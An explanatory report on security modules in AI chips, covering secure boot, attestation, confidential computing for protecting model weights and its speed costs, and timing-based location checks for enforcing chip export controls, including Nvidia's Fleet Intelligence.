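# One on-chip security module for protecting AI model weights, enforcing export controls and limiting chip use

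## The security module on an AI chip and the four jobs proposed for it

A security module is a small dedicated processor, on or beside a larger chip, that holds secret keys and controls which firmware the larger chip may run. Firmware is the low-level software that starts a device and operates its hardware. iPhones and the servers in Google's data centres have used this kind of hardware for years. The processors that train and run AI models now contain it too, mainly so that a customer who rents one can keep data and models secret from the company operating the machine. Several proposals would also use it to prove where a chip is, stop the chip from running without a valid licence, or limit what the chip computes.

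### AI chips, model weights and export controls

An AI chip is a data-centre processor designed for the arithmetic of neural networks, mainly multiplying large tables of numbers. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), descended from the chips that draw video games, and Nvidia is the leading designer. Its H100, from 2022, has about 80 billion transistors. Developers of the most capable models connect very large numbers of these chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 H100s as an example. It also explains that governance proposals focus on hardware because data and algorithms are easy to copy, whereas a chip is a physical object that only a few companies can make. In 2023 high-end AI chips were less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced, so rules for them need not affect many other chips.

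Training an AI model produces a set of numbers called the model weights. A leading developer spends hundreds of millions of dollars or more to obtain them. Anyone who copies the file that holds them has the model without paying for training, and without whatever restrictions the developer placed on its use. Encryption can protect the file on a disk or crossing a network, but the weights must be unencrypted in the chip's own memory while the model runs, so their secrecy then depends on the chip.

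The United States restricts exports of the most powerful AI chips under two control categories, 3A090 for the chips and 4A090 for computers and components that contain them. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Commerce Department reviews applications to sell chips to China case by case, with conditions, if the chips are no more powerful than Nvidia's H200. It presumes denial for anything more powerful. The stated aim is to maintain American technological superiority. Supporters of the controls also fear that hostile states or groups could use advanced AI for cyberattacks, biological weapons or mass surveillance.

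These controls apply when a chip is sold. After that, neither the exporter nor the Commerce Department can reliably tell who holds it. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a reported case. A smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. Because officials cannot track individual chips, they apply the controls to every chip above a performance threshold, regardless of buyer or use.

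### From power-on to running firmware

The module relies on public-key signatures. A signer has a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. To sign a file, the signer computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes, and transforms the hash with the private key. In RSA, a scheme that Nvidia uses for its firmware, the signature on a hash h is s = hᵈ mod n, where d is the private key. The checker computes sᵉ mod n from the public numbers e and n, and accepts the file if the result equals h. (In practice, the signer first pads h to the length of n.) Working out d from e and n is as hard as factoring n, which at 3,072 bits is far larger than any number of this kind that anyone has publicly factored.

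An AI chip checks the manufacturer's signature on its firmware and later signs reports for outsiders to check.

The Foundation Security Processor is the first unit to run when an Nvidia Hopper chip, such as the H100, or a newer Blackwell chip powers on. It starts from code in read-only memory, which nobody can change after manufacture, and does not wait for the server's main processor. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes it as the chip's internal root of trust, the part that every later check assumes is working correctly. No other part of the chip can make up for a fault in the root of trust, so designers try to keep it small and fixed.

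The server's driver, the program through which the operating system controls the chip, then places the next piece of firmware in ordinary memory. It sends the security processor the firmware's address and hash, a public key and a signature. If the signature is valid, the security processor starts the firmware, which in turn checks and starts a larger program that manages the chip's memory and engines. This sequence, called secure boot, stops if any check fails. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the hardware also blocks any change to the loaded firmware until the next reset, so that the chip runs only code Nvidia has signed.

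The public key is sent in the same message as the firmware, so an attacker could sign hostile firmware with their own key, include the matching public key, and pass the signature check. To prevent this, the chip also needs an unchangeable record of which keys to accept. Whoever holds the private key that matches this record is the signing authority, which for Nvidia's chips is Nvidia, and decides which firmware every chip of that design will run.

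A signature shows who issued a piece of firmware, but it doesn't prevent someone from reinstalling an old version. If version 5 has a flaw that version 6 fixes, version 5 still has a valid signature, so an attacker with access to the machine could reinstall it and exploit the flaw. Rollback protection prevents this by having the chip store the lowest version number it will accept, which can only increase. For example, NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* states that customers who use the security features on Hopper systems with firmware 1.8.0 or later may not be able to return to 1.7.1 or earlier.

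The version number must be kept in secure memory, which holds its contents without power and which only one designated part of the chip can read or write. A counter that never goes down is harder to build than it sounds, because an attacker may cut the power while the chip is saving a new value. O'Gara and colleagues discuss one option, which is to burn a microscopic fuse each time the number goes up, since a burnt fuse is hard to restore. This works for a number that changes a few times a year, but not for counting a chip's arithmetic operations, which would take far too many fuses.

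### How a chip proves what it is running

Secure boot protects the chip, but it doesn't let a customer across a network confirm that the machine is an H100 with sound firmware. Attestation makes this possible by having the chip sign a report of its hardware, firmware and settings, which a remote party then checks.

The report relies on the device key, a secret unique to one chip. Nvidia publishes little about how this works, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed it for the H100 by instrumenting Nvidia's open-source drivers, intercepting traffic between software and chip, and comparing the results with patents. At the factory, Nvidia burns the device key into fuses that only one security processor on the chip can read. It also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia GPU. When the chip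 starts, it derives a second key from the device key and hashes of the firmware it has loaded, so altered firmware would yield a different key. The chip signs its reports with this second key, which it certifies with the device key.

A program the customer trusts, called the verifier, checks the report. It first collects a chain of five certificates that leads from the chip's reporting key up to Nvidia's root certificate. It replaces the root certificate with its own copy, in case a compromised driver has supplied a false one, and queries an Nvidia server to check whether the company has revoked any of the others. It then compares the report's 64 records, each containing the hash of a component or setting, with reference values that Nvidia publishes for the same firmware and driver versions. If any record fails to match, the verifier treats the chip as not being in the expected state.

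The verifier also needs to know that the report is fresh. Otherwise, a dishonest operator could save a good report, change the firmware and then send the old report again. To prevent this, the verifier sends a nonce, a random number used only once, with each request and accepts only a signed report that contains it. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, a reference list of the fields in an attestation result, includes the nonce and whether secure boot was on.

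Nvidia divides this work among several small processors, and its talks and patents are inconsistent about which one produces the report. Gu and colleagues think the choice doesn't affect security, because the candidate processors are all inside the same trusted boundary. For the same reason, describing them as a single security module does little harm.

Attestation depends on keeping the device key secret, because anyone who extracted it could sign false reports on another machine, and they would look genuine. Nvidia designed its protection to withstand software attacks, rollback and simple physical attacks, such as a probe on the connection between the server's processor and the GPU. Nertney and Mandakolathur list sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope. A company that rents machines from a reputable cloud provider can probably accept that limit. It is more serious for export controls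 because, as O'Gara and colleagues point out, the attacker may be the chip's own user, who has physical access to the hardware and plenty of time.

### Four jobs, reporting and enforcement

Four jobs could build on these parts. For weight protection, a developer sends encrypted weights to a chip and releases the decryption key only after the chip passes attestation. For location verification, a server at a known place sends the chip a nonce and times the signed reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay puts an upper limit on the distance between them. An operating licence is a signed, expiring permission that the chip reads, and without a valid one the chip stops or slows down. It is separate from the export licence that a government grants to a seller. A workload limit is a hardware-enforced rule on how much a chip may compute or how many chips may work together.

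The four jobs are not equally mature. Nvidia already sells technology that can protect weights as confidential computing, which is meant to stop a machine's operator from reading the data in any workload. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated the readiness of 20 mechanisms, classing timing-based location checks as near-term engineering work and on-chip counting of operations and hardware off-switches as still needing research.

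The jobs also differ in whether the chip reports or enforces. In reporting, the chip proves a fact and somebody else decides what to do about it. In enforcement, the chip refuses to run, or runs slowly, unless a condition holds. Today's hardware already does both, since attestation is reporting and secure boot is enforcement. Location verification in its basic form only reports. Operating licences and workload limits enforce, although the counter behind a workload limit could instead sign a statement of the total and leave the chip running. Weight protection is a mixed case because the chip reports and the developer's key server can refuse to release the key, which leaves the decision with the owner of the weights.

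CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) draws much the same distinction between "verification" and "operating licenses". It finds licences useful in cases such as when an owner acquired the chip in breach of an export agreement or a user refuses a verification process that the law requires. It also suggests an early form of licence as a precaution for exports already planned to places where diversion is likely. A report is of little use against an owner who ignores the rules unless an official can follow it with a fine, an inspection or a refusal to ship more chips. A chip that stops by itself needs no such follow-up, which makes enforcement attractive against smuggling.

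Mistakes are more serious when a chip needs a licence to run than when it only reports its location. A wrong location report may start an inquiry, but the chip keeps working. A licence that fails to arrive, because of a technical fault or a foreign government's decision, can idle a data centre, so it matters more who holds the signing key. Location reporting can also become part of an off-switch, without any change to how the chip measures its location, if a licence server renews permissions only for chips that report from approved countries.

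All four jobs rely on keys, signatures and checked firmware, so one module might be able to do them all. Sharing a module would avoid building and hardening the same parts several times. But a single breach could then defeat several protections at once, and whoever controls the module would gain power over every chip that carries it.

Two groups have proposed something close to a shared module. In January 2024, CNAS sketched a hardened security module for every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip unless its firmware and, where applicable, its operating licence were up to date. In papers from 2024 and 2025, James Petrie and colleagues proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG). In this design, an additional processor inside a protective enclosure monitors the AI chip's work and applies rules that authorised parties can update. US bills since 2025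 cover only part of this. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the Chip Security Act concerns the location of exported chips, and its draft would accept facility inspections or company declarations instead of a signal from the chip.

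## How the module protects model weights

A developer that runs its model on rented machines has to put the weights on computers whose operating system, disks and network belong to the operator. Confidential computing is meant to let the operator run the model without being able to copy the weights, and the security module provides the chip's attestation report. In Nvidia's current design, software on the server's main processor receives the key to the weights, not the module, so the secrecy of the weights depends on both that software and the module.

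### From encrypted file to running model

The developer first encrypts the weights W with a random data key K, then encrypts K with a master key M that stays on a key server. The encrypted weights, E(K, W), and the encrypted key, E(M, K), are unreadable without M, so both can be kept in ordinary cloud storage. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explains how a rented machine can then obtain K.

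The AI chip can't do this alone, because the program that loads and runs the model executes partly on the server's main processor, called the host processor. Nvidia's confidential computing therefore needs a host processor that supports confidential virtual machines, such as an Intel processor with TDX or an AMD processor with SEV-SNP. A virtual machine is a software-defined computer that shares a physical server with others. The host processor encrypts a confidential virtual machine's memory with a key that the operator never has. It also hashes the machine's software at launch and can sign its own attestation report.

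The key release then takes four steps:

1. The virtual machine creates a temporary key pair and obtains a signed report that contains the public key.
2. It sends the key server this report, evidence that the GPU has passed attestation, and the encrypted data key E(M, K).
3. The key server checks the signatures and compares the reported hashes with values the developer has approved.
4. If everything matches, the server recovers K, encrypts it with the temporary public key and sends it back.

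The operator's software carries these messages but can't read K, because only the virtual machine has the matching private key. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* likewise describes a model that stays encrypted until both the hardware and the software pass verification.

The virtual machine now decrypts the weights in its own memory, which the GPU cannot read. It encrypts them again with one of the session keys that it and the GPU derived from a shared secret at start-up, then puts the result in a staging buffer, ordinary memory that both the GPU and the operator can access. The GPU copies the data from there, checks that nobody has altered it and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a shorter route, in which only the AI chip can obtain K and the host processor relays data it cannot read, so the developer would not have to trust the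 host processor with the weights.

Inside the protected region the weights are unencrypted, and a firewall blocks the host's access. Gu and colleagues tested how much of an H100 remains visible by reading its 16 megabytes of control-register addresses, through which a host manages the chip, four bytes at a time. With confidential mode on, 99.78 per cent of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 locations still gave values, and Nvidia has not documented what all of them do. The mode also blocks other companies' devices from reading the GPU's memory directly. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) identifies this as a possible obstacle to monitoring workloads.

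Large models need several GPUs, which exchange intermediate results over NVLink, Nvidia's high-speed connection. Blackwell chips can encrypt this traffic too.

### Which part holds which secret

| Part | Secrets | Checks and protections |
|---|---|---|
| Security module | Device key, the reporting key derived from it, and session keys for commands | Checks firmware signatures, signs the GPU's report, erases protected memory |
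| Rest of the AI chip | Session keys for copying data in and out | Blocks the host from protected memory and keeps computing units inside it |
| Host processor | Key to the virtual machine's memory; the virtual machine itself holds K and the weights while loading | Isolates the virtual machine from the operator and reports its software |
| Key server | Master key M | Compares reports with approved values and applies the developer's release policy |

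On an H100, the virtual machine and the GPU share 44 session keys. Gu and colleagues found that 32 of them belong to the engines that copy data, and the other 12 belong to two of the small processors that make up the security module.

An attacker who takes over the virtual machine gets past the GPU's protection without touching the module, because the virtual machine handles the unencrypted weights and configures the GPU. Researchers have found security flaws in both Intel's and AMD's versions of the virtual machine. Gu and colleagues also found weaknesses in the traffic between the virtual machine and the GPU. Nvidia encrypts the contents of management commands but leaves most of the surrounding bookkeeping readable, so a hostile operator could reorder, repeat or drop commands. Gu and colleagues reported this to Nvidia. They could not assess the path used by CUDA, Nvidia's system for running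 programs on GPUs, because much of its software is closed.

### From one GPU to a full rack

Nvidia introduced confidential computing for GPUs in 2023 with Hopper, the first GPU family to support it according to *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024). At first it protected one GPU at a time. In its August release notes, NVIDIA (2025) still listed only single-GPU operation for Blackwell. For Hopper it also listed Protected PCIe, a mode that gives one customer a whole server of eight GPUs and four NVLink switches, and relies on that exclusive use to keep the links between GPUs private.

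Encrypted NVLink makes it possible to give a confidential customer a smaller share of a server's GPUs. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) hosted two confidential customers at once on a server with eight Blackwell B300 GPUs. Each customer had two GPUs and could not see the other's. Data moved between a customer's two GPUs at 510 gigabytes per second. The system offers groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs, but a software bug stopped Yin and Wang from running work on all eight together.

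They also identified a gap in what the customer can verify. The Fabric Manager, a program on the operator's side, sets up the switches and decides where NVLink traffic can go. Neither it nor its routing tables appear in any attestation report, so a customer with several GPUs has to trust the operator's setup.

Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, extends the protection to a full rack. According to VentureBeat, the Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 host processors. Nvidia says the system is in full production. A rack is enough to serve many models, but the largest training runs use thousands of times as many chips and must send data between racks. The published measurements on Blackwell cover only a single server. Petrie and Aarne suggest that Nvidia may have to change its restrictions on direct memory access to make confidential computing efficient across servers.

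### What it costs in speed

Confidential mode barely slows the GPU's arithmetic. On a B300, Yin and Wang measured matrix multiplication at 99.8 per cent of normal speed. The slowdown comes from communication, and its size depends heavily on the software.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared runs on one server with eight B200s, with confidential mode on and off. With well-configured software, a model of 229 billion parameters lost about 1.5 per cent of its output speed on four GPUs and about 3 per cent on eight. An unmodified serving program running a smaller model on one GPU lost 34 to 39 per cent. The program normally reads back each result while the GPU starts the next step, but in confidential mode the GPU had to wait. In a test with another model, patches that restored the overlap brought the loss below 1 per cent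 in most cases.

Confidential mode also slows the many small commands that the host sends for each step of text generation, raising the time per command from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. vLLM, a widely used program, sends about 185 commands per step, so the extra 12.25 microseconds per command adds about 2.3 milliseconds to a step that otherwise takes 4.5. Its rate of output fell by a third. Recording the commands once and replaying them as a single batch avoids most of this delay. In a synthetic test, batching cut the added time per step from 141 per cent to 4 per cent.

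Yin and Wang, also using vLLM, found losses of 13 to 27 per cent for several models running at full load on a B300. They attribute the losses to small data copies, not commands. In one profile, 1,138 copies each took 1,357 microseconds longer than normal, which accounts for 1.54 of the 1.56 seconds lost. Changing one scheduling setting raised output from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, compared with 4,522 with confidential mode off. Most of their figures come from single runs, whereas Asad and Grunseid repeated their main comparison five times. The 1 to 3 per cent figure is therefore the better guide to what careful configuration can achieve. An operator who switches the feature on without tuning it may lose much more.

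The problem may grow with faster chips, because the connection to the host hasn't sped up at the same rate. The same workload lost about 10 per cent on a slower Blackwell card and about 26 per cent on the B300. Loading the weights is also slow by default. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 59-gibibyte model, and cut this to 8.4 seconds with a loader that kept several secure channels ready.

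Training is harder to speed up. Asad and Grunseid measured a 10 to 13 per cent loss of speed on eight GPUs, all of it from encrypting the traffic between them. That is a considerable loss for a large training run, and it excludes any slowdown from encrypting traffic between servers.

### What developers have asked for and built

OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) put confidential computing on AI chips first among six proposed security measures. OpenAI wanted weights to stay encrypted until they reached the GPU, and to be encrypted for particular GPUs so that only chips belonging to authorised parties could decrypt them. It called the technology nascent and did not expect the GPU versions to be flawless, given the record of confidential computing on ordinary processors. For physical security, it suggested research into remote "kill switches" that would isolate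 a data centre or wipe its data after a suspected break-in. These would protect the developer against thieves, unlike the operating licences in other proposals, which would restrict the chip's owner.

A year later, Pattern Labs and Anthropic published a more detailed paper, which is a reference design and does not describe a system that Anthropic runs. Its strictest requirements come from a 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation, that defines five levels of security for model weights. The top two, SL4 and SL5, are for models whose theft would be dangerous, and must withstand attackers ranging from state-sponsored groups to the most capable nation states. At these levels, the protected environment must resist physical attack, the key to the weights must be created inside it and never leave it, and its code must be audited and signed.

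The rule about the key affects where the key server can be. The easiest choice is the cloud provider's own key service, but the provider could then bypass the release policy and decrypt the weights. A server on the developer's premises avoids that, although the developer has to build it securely and connect it to the data centre over an outside network. At SL4 and above, the key service has to run inside the protected environment. This is awkward because some current environments have no permanent storage and would lose the key when they shut down.

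The services now on the market mostly advertise user privacy. Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, sells Model Vault Encrypted, which Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes as running models in a confidential virtual machine with GPU protection. Cohere's *Security Model* says the goal is to prevent both Cohere and its infrastructure provider from reading a customer's prompts and responses. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a forum post, says that Apple, Google and Meta all have similar systems in production. The same technology can protect weights, but only if the developer also controls the release of the decryption key.

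### Physical attacks and stolen credentials

Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* excludes side channels, which are indirect clues such as timing or power use. It also excludes physical attacks on the confidential virtual machine, and Nvidia excludes physical attacks on the GPU too. Gu and colleagues give the example of an attacker who opens the chip's package to probe its internal connections or memory. This is difficult and could easily destroy the chip, but a successful probe could read the weights directly because the memory is unencrypted.

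A developer can reduce the risk of physical attack by choosing a data centre with good guards. But the developer must then trust the cloud provider again, at least for physical security, as Bellemare (2024) points out in *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs*. Today's products also still fall short of the physical protection that RAND calls for at SL4 and SL5. CNAS argues that research into stronger hardware would help both weight protection and chip governance, because the two face many of the same threats.

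Weights can also be stolen without attacking the chip. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an intruder who takes over a developer's cloud administrator account, finds the encrypted weights in storage and edits the key server's policy to grant themselves access. The server then releases the key to the weights, and every GPU involved still passes attestation. An employee allowed to edit that policy could do the same. NVIDIA therefore excludes compromised key-release administrators from its threat model.

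Attestation also doesn't show whether approved software is safe. If an attacker inserts malicious code into the virtual machine before the developer approves it, the hashes will match and the key server will release K. A thief can likewise exploit an old version with a known flaw if the developer forgets to remove it from the approved list. A thief who has only the encrypted file can keep it in the hope of obtaining the key or breaking the encryption later.

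Before the weights are encrypted for deployment, researchers need them on training systems, where a thief who steals a researcher's login may be able to copy them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest training inside a protected environment, so that even the developer's staff never have direct access, but leave the design for others. In the meantime, developers rely on ordinary controls. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* reports that OpenAI required several people to approve access to unreleased weights and restricted the traffic that could leave its systems. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key server offline except when a machine needs to load the weights.

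## How a chip can prove where it is

Like weight protection, a location check relies on the chip's signature, but it also measures how quickly the signed reply arrives. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply must have come from nearby, whatever the chip's owner has done to the server or the network. Network researchers have known since at least 2004 that they can locate a computer by timing its replies, and an AI chip's signature adds proof of which device replied.

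### Timing a signed reply

The check starts at a landmark, a trusted server in a known place. The landmark notes the time and sends the chip a nonce. The chip signs the nonce with its device key (or, on Nvidia's chips, with the reporting key that the device key certifies) and sends it back. The landmark notes the time again and checks the signature. If the round trip took T milliseconds, and the chip needs at least t milliseconds to process and sign the nonce, then the distance d between them has an upper limit:

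d ≤ v(T − t)/2

Here v is the signal's speed, and the division by two accounts for the signal's round trip. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre and 300 km in a vacuum.

Suppose a landmark in Singapore receives a valid reply after 10 milliseconds. Ignoring the signing time, the chip is within 200 × 10/2 = 1,000 km if the signal travelled through ordinary fibre. But a smuggler might build a radio link, and radio waves travel through air at almost their vacuum speed. A cautious verifier therefore assumes a speed of 300 km per millisecond, which gives a limit of 1,500 km. That rules out Hainan, China's southern island province, which is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, and the mainland, which is about 2,200 km away at its nearest point. At the same assumed speed, any reply in less than about 13 milliseconds would rule out both.

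If the chip needs at least 4 milliseconds to sign, subtracting that time reduces the two limits to 600 and 900 km. But if it could sign in 1 millisecond, the verifier would have subtracted 3 milliseconds too many, and a chip up to 450 km beyond the calculated limit could pass. Setting the signing time, t, to zero is safe but less precise. The landmark can also fetch the chip's certificates beforehand, so that the timed exchange includes only one signature.

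One landmark places the chip somewhere inside a circle, and several landmarks place it where their circles overlap. *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (Mulligan, 2025) says this gives a rough position, good enough to tell whether a chip is still in the country that imported it. Checking an exported chip is easier than searching for an unknown computer, because the owner has already declared where the chip is. The verifier needs a landmark near the declared site and doesn't need one in China.

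How near the chip must be to the landmark depends on the distance to the closest restricted border. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so for a landmark there to rule out China, assuming signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, T − t would have to be less than about 0.9 milliseconds. With a limit that short, a small error in the signing time matters a great deal.

### Delays, silence and stolen keys

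An owner can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it look nearer, because the chip can't sign a nonce it hasn't received. A smuggler's machine in Singapore could intercept the nonce, but it would have to forward it to the chip in China and wait for the signature. The check only works if the nonce is unpredictable. Otherwise the smuggler could have the chip sign it in advance and store the signature in Singapore.

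The check can therefore show that a chip is outside China, but it can rarely show that a chip is inside. A fast reply to a landmark in Hong Kong would show that, but a smuggler can easily prevent one. Cables take detours and networks get congested, so a slow reply could come from a chip in Shenzhen or from one in Malaysia with a poor connection. If the reply to the Singapore landmark takes 40 milliseconds, the chip is within 4,000 km, assuming the signal travels at fibre speed, and that range includes much of China.

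Repeating the check helps because congestion can only slow a reply, so the fastest reply gives the tightest limit on the chip's distance. Mulligan notes that deliberate delay would probably make the range of possible locations suspiciously large, perhaps the whole globe, and so alert regulators. One slow reply is weak evidence, but a chip that stays slow for weeks while others at the same site answer quickly is a good candidate for inspection.

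An owner can also disconnect the chip altogether. A chip that doesn't respond may be in a smuggler's data centre, but it may also be broken, in storage or on a network that its owner keeps off the internet for security. A location system therefore needs a list of where each chip should be and people to find out why any of them aren't responding.

All of this assumes the device key stays in the chip. Someone who extracted it could install a copy on a server in Singapore, which would answer every check within a few milliseconds while the chip ran in China. Better clocks and more landmarks would not reveal the fraud. James Petrie, the flexHEG researcher, told Mulligan that the key is very small and difficult to remove. Doing so would take highly specialised tools, which a determined attacker might have.

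Because each chip has its own key, a smuggler with 2,400 chips would need to extract 2,400 keys. That makes the attack much less attractive, unless someone finds a flaw that exposes many keys with little effort. To address the threat of extraction, Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying each GPU by a fingerprint of its hardware instead of a stored key. The method re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy in small-scale tests. Identifying chips in a fleet of hundreds of thousands would be harder, since there would be more chances for two to look alike.

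### Satellites, network addresses and inspectors

GPS is poorly suited to proving where a chip is, because its signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre and an owner can imitate them with a transmitter. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, concludes that timing replies would be much less precise than GPS but much harder to fake, and still precise enough to help enforce export controls.

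Looking up a chip's network address is even cheaper. The address shows which network the chip appears to use, and public databases link networks to places. But an owner can send the chip's traffic through a relay in another country, as people do when they use a virtual private network to watch foreign television.

An inspector who visits the data centre and reads the serial numbers gets better evidence, but it only shows where the chips were that day. The smuggler in CNAS's Malaysian case installed the chips for the inspection, then shipped them to China. Inspectors are also scarce, and Mulligan describes the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls, as badly underfunded.

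*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), assesses these options. In it, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared physical inspections, inspections by video or mail, inventory software, and geolocation by satellite, network lookup or timed replies. They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timed replies met all four criteria. Feldgoise explained to Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that the others fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy.

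To choose between the remaining two methods, inspections and timed replies, the researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Timed replies detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections in every scenario. That consistency is useful because nobody knows how many chips smugglers move. Tavenner cites an estimate of more than 450,000 taken into China in 2024 and 2025, but prosecutors and journalists have documented only some of the schemes. Feldgoise still wants inspections as a supplement, because officials can use a failed check to decide where to send an inspector, who can find out what happened.

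CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and expects two benefits. Failed checks would give investigators leads, and the expense of evading the system would deter some smuggling, though Feldgoise thinks it is impossible to know how much. CSET is cautious about the method's overall value and believes the debate has paid too little attention to its weaknesses.

Two of those weaknesses would remain even if nobody extracted a key. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, so the method can't reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart. It also can't show who is using the chip. A Chinese company could rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet, and the chip would pass every location check because it is in Malaysia.

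The paper also recommends letting companies choose their own method at first, provided it meets the four criteria. The Bureau could later require whichever method worked best. One organisation would keep track of where every chip should be, even after several resales, since a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. CSET proposes that an independent body, certified by the Bureau, run the landmarks and the servers that collect the results. This would avoid the conflict of interest that a chip seller might have in reporting its own customers.

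### Accuracy and cost in practice

In a demonstration, a start-up had an Nvidia H100 chip exchange messages with Google data centres around the world. Kellerman reports in *This Chip will Self-Destruct* that the response times located the chip to within 500 km. That would be enough to show that a chip in Singapore is outside China, since the nearest part of China is four times as far away, but it would not be enough in Hanoi. CSET's figure of 32 km is a best case. It corresponds to a round trip through fibre of about a third of a millisecond, after subtracting the time the chip takes to sign its reply. Where accuracy falls between these two figures depends mostly on how close the landmarks are and how directly the cables run. Neither figure measures how well the method works against an owner who is trying to cheat.

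Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes what is probably the same H100 demonstration, which used Google Cloud Run servers that anyone can rent. A regulator could therefore start without building its own landmarks, but it would have to trust the cloud company to report each server's location correctly. Transformer also cites IAPS's estimate that a dedicated network would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Spread over a million chips, the higher figure is $12.50 per chip a year.

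The chips would need new firmware, which IAPS researchers think Nvidia might be able to roll out for less than $1 million. IAPS found that a purely software-based scheme seemed feasible in the near future and relatively cheap. These estimates cover servers and firmware, but not the people who would investigate failed checks. If many honest owners have slow connections or keep chips offline, investigations could easily cost more than the servers.

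### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has a tool that reports where its chips are, although it first promoted it for other purposes. In December 2025 the company announced an optional monitoring service that would let data-centre operators track power use, memory bandwidth and the health of connections, and find overheating or failing parts. A software agent on each server sends these measurements to Nvidia's cloud. TechSpot describes a dashboard that shows an operator's hardware worldwide, then by site and by individual machine. The service, now called Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026 at no charge, according to Converge Digest (2026).

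Fleet Intelligence also uses attestation. Its agent collects the GPU's signed evidence, and a remote service run by NVIDIA checks it. Fleet Intelligence monitors Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems, but a summary on daily.dev, a site for software developers, lists attestation only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin. By that account, an H100, which is a Hopper chip, can appear on the dashboard without attestation.

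Attestation alone doesn't establish a location, because the chip can't detect where it is. If the location comes from the agent, an operator who controls the server may be able to falsify it. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool also uses communications latency, the delay in messages. This could be the check described above if the chip itself signs the timed reply. Nvidia's announcements describe attestation and location reporting but don't explain whether they work together in this way.

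On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence as part of its export compliance. These newer cloud companies, which mainly rent out GPUs, would use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. Nvidia said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that its staff would continue to visit customers' sites. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia gave no start date, did not list the chips affected and did not say what would happen to a provider that refused.

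The announcement changed Nvidia's public position. The company had earlier confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in but, according to Newsroom America, would not say whether this could prevent smuggling. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that the company had deployed Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling, but added that no company could stop it alone. Congress is considering whether to make location checks compulsory, and chip companies have disputed whether that is feasible.

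The tool already covers 100,000 GPUs, fewer than a quarter of the number that smugglers may have taken into China in two years. Those GPUs belong to operators who chose to install it. Requiring the tool would reach less willing customers, but it would still miss a shell company that buys through a reseller and never installs the agent, unless Nvidia or the Bureau notices that the chips have not reported.

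Honest operators may have their own reasons to prove where their chips are. A sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server company with customers in Malaysia, said the company would adopt Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool if that helped customers get approval for GPUs (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). O'Gara and colleagues had already argued that reliable evidence of location could let companies keep selling to countries that might otherwise face tighter controls because of smuggling.

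### What the module has to do

A timed location check needs few of the security module's functions. The module has to keep the device key secret and sign each nonce it receives quickly, in a time that doesn't vary much. The landmark measures the response time, so the chip doesn't need a trustworthy clock. It also doesn't need a counter that survives a loss of power or a way to stop its own work.

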